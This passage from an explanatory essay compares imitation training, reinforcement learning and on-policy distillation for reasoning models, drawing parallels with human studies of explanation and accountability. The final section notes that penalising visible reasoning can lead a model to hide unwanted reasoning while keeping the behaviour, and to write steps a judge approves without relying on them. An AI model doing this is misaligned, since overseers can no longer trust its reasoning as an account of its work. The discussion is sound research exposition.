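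A fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent is too steep to be a loss of navigating skill alone. The model probably kept answering "north" where only "left" or "right" counted. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reproduces the earlier results and finds that models stop following changed instructions as imitation training goes on. The likely reason is that every training example used the same wording, so the models never had to read the rule. A pupil whose worksheets all said "simplify" might also stop reading the instructions. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows a weakness in the training examples.

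The slogan also has theoretical support. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses models that learn to find routes through a network. Imitation teaches them which next stop was most common in the examples for a given position and destination. If the examples contain a route from A to B and another from B to C, but none from A to C, imitation gives the model no way to join them, while reinforcement learning lets it try.

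The most thorough reply concerns the amount of training data. In a typical comparison, reinforcement learning uses eight attempts at every problem, while imitation uses one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 12 kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did worse with one solution per problem, but nearly matched reinforcement learning when given as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. When the researchers added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, the two methods performed equally well. A further version of imitation, with a tenth of its solutions taken from a stronger model, did better than reinforcement learning.

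Larger collections contained more of the rare solution methods, and Hou and colleagues think this is why they helped. Solutions from a version of the same model that had gone through reinforcement learning worked better than those from the stronger model alone. This slightly weakens the case against the slogan, because most of the solutions that the model learned to imitate had been found through reinforcement learning.

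Some of the difference may also come from the format of the answers. A model that imitated the stronger model scored 1.1 percent on one test outside mathematics, where guessing would score about 10 percent because most questions have ten options. Its answers were probably not in a form that the test could read. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this dispute, reports that imitation before reinforcement learning seems to help weak models and can harm strong ones, and that some claimed advantages of other ways of combining the two came from software errors.

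The slogan is therefore more accurate for narrow examples than for imitation in general. The lesson for step supervision is that a model can follow every demonstrated step closely without having learned which features of the question the steps should depend on.

### A teacher who scores every word

Imitation has another weakness, which more examples don't fully remove. The model is trained to continue someone else's text but in use has to continue its own, so its first mistake may put it in a situation that its examples never covered. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, therefore applied token-by-token targets from a teacher model to the student model's own attempts.

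In a common version of this method, the score of a token is

log(teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token).

Suppose the student has written "12/24, so I". The student gives "strike" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, so writing "strike" scores −3.7. The student gives "divide" 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, so writing "divide" scores +0.6. The teacher also scores whatever the student writes after "strike", so the student gets guidance in situations that would never arise in the teacher's own solutions.

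This method gives the student guidance as detailed as in imitation while letting it practice on its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, and it can be very efficient. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-weight model reached 74.4 percent on the 2024 AIME after this training. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6 percent and took about ten times as much computation. Xiang and colleagues got worse results from token targets, but their teacher had seen the solution, whereas the Qwen team's teacher was a stronger model working from the question alone.

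Such training can make the answer depend more or less on the steps, depending on how the teacher treats a mistaken solution. Suppose the student wrongly writes that 64 ÷ 16 is 3 and is about to give its answer. A teacher that relies on the written line will favour 1/3. A teacher that works out the fraction for itself will favour 1/4, and the student will learn to give the right answer after a wrong line. Its accuracy will then rise, but its answer will depend less on its steps.

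### Procedures, concepts and explanations in people

People also give explanations that have little to do with what they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. This resembles the hint test, and it is a reason not to think that only machines give unfaithful explanations.

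Mathematics teachers are familiar with a related gap between carrying out a procedure and understanding why it works. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999), in *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, gave children problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. Many children add everything before the equals sign and write 12, or add all the numbers and write 15. The researchers taught some children that the two sides must be equal, and others a procedure for finding the missing number. Both groups understood the equals sign better afterwards. The children taught the principle could also work out correct procedures themselves, and adapted these to new problems more successfully than those taught the procedure.

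Learning a procedure can still improve understanding. When Rittle-Johnson, Siegler and Alibali (2001) taught children to place decimals on a number line, those who began with a better grasp of the concepts gained more skill, and those who gained more skill went on to understand the concepts better. The researchers describe this as an iterative process. It is a good reason to use step feedback in schools, since practising sound steps can lead a child to the idea behind them. The same may not hold for a language model, because in the maze experiments the model learned to write the steps of a procedure and to solve the problem as two separate skills.

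Psychologists have also compared people who must justify how they decide with people who answer for their results. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. The audience should care about accuracy and about the process more than the result, and its own views should be unknown.

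The last condition, that the audience's views are unknown, is the hardest to meet when training a model. People who know their audience's views tend to shift towards them, which saves the effort of thinking. In reinforcement learning, a policy starts with no information about the scorer's preferences, but every score provides some, and after thousands of updates those preferences are effectively no longer unknown.

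Later tests suggest that the advantage of judging the process is more limited. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people predict an outcome from several clues. Holding them accountable for their process improved their judgement when each clue simply added to the total, but not when the clues interacted. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a ten-month tournament for forecasting world events, with more than a thousand people randomly assigned to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for thinking in recommended ways, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on process shared more useful knowledge with others, and combining the two kinds of accountability kept some of both benefits.

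The recommended way of thinking can only help as far as it fits the task. In the tournament, forecasters could learn from results when the usual advice was wrong, but a judge of their process would have kept rewarding them for following it. A fixed step scorer has the same limitation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because accountability works partly through people's concern for how others see them.

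### Wrong steps and forbidden thoughts

Penalising unwanted reasoning in a model's visible text can remove it from the text without changing the behaviour. People sometimes cite this as an argument against all feedback on reasoning, because any such feedback might teach a model to write whatever the judge approves.

Defenders of step feedback reply that marking a step as incorrect differs from marking a thought as forbidden. A model can avoid the penalty for a forbidden thought by leaving it out, but to avoid the penalty for a wrong step it has to write a right one. On a problem it can't solve otherwise, that step helps it reach the answer, so the same change earns both the reward for sound steps and the reward for right answers. The results of Yu and colleagues give this reply some indirect support, since imitating good steps made answers both more accurate and more dependent on the reasoning.

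The reply is much weaker for the pupil who strikes out the sixes in her head. She doesn't need the division to get 1/4, so she can satisfy the teacher by adding an approved sentence without changing her method. With 12/24, striking out the twos gives her 1/4, which no correct division can produce. She then has to give up either the sound steps or her answer, and the teacher has a chance to see the method that was hidden in her work on 16/64.
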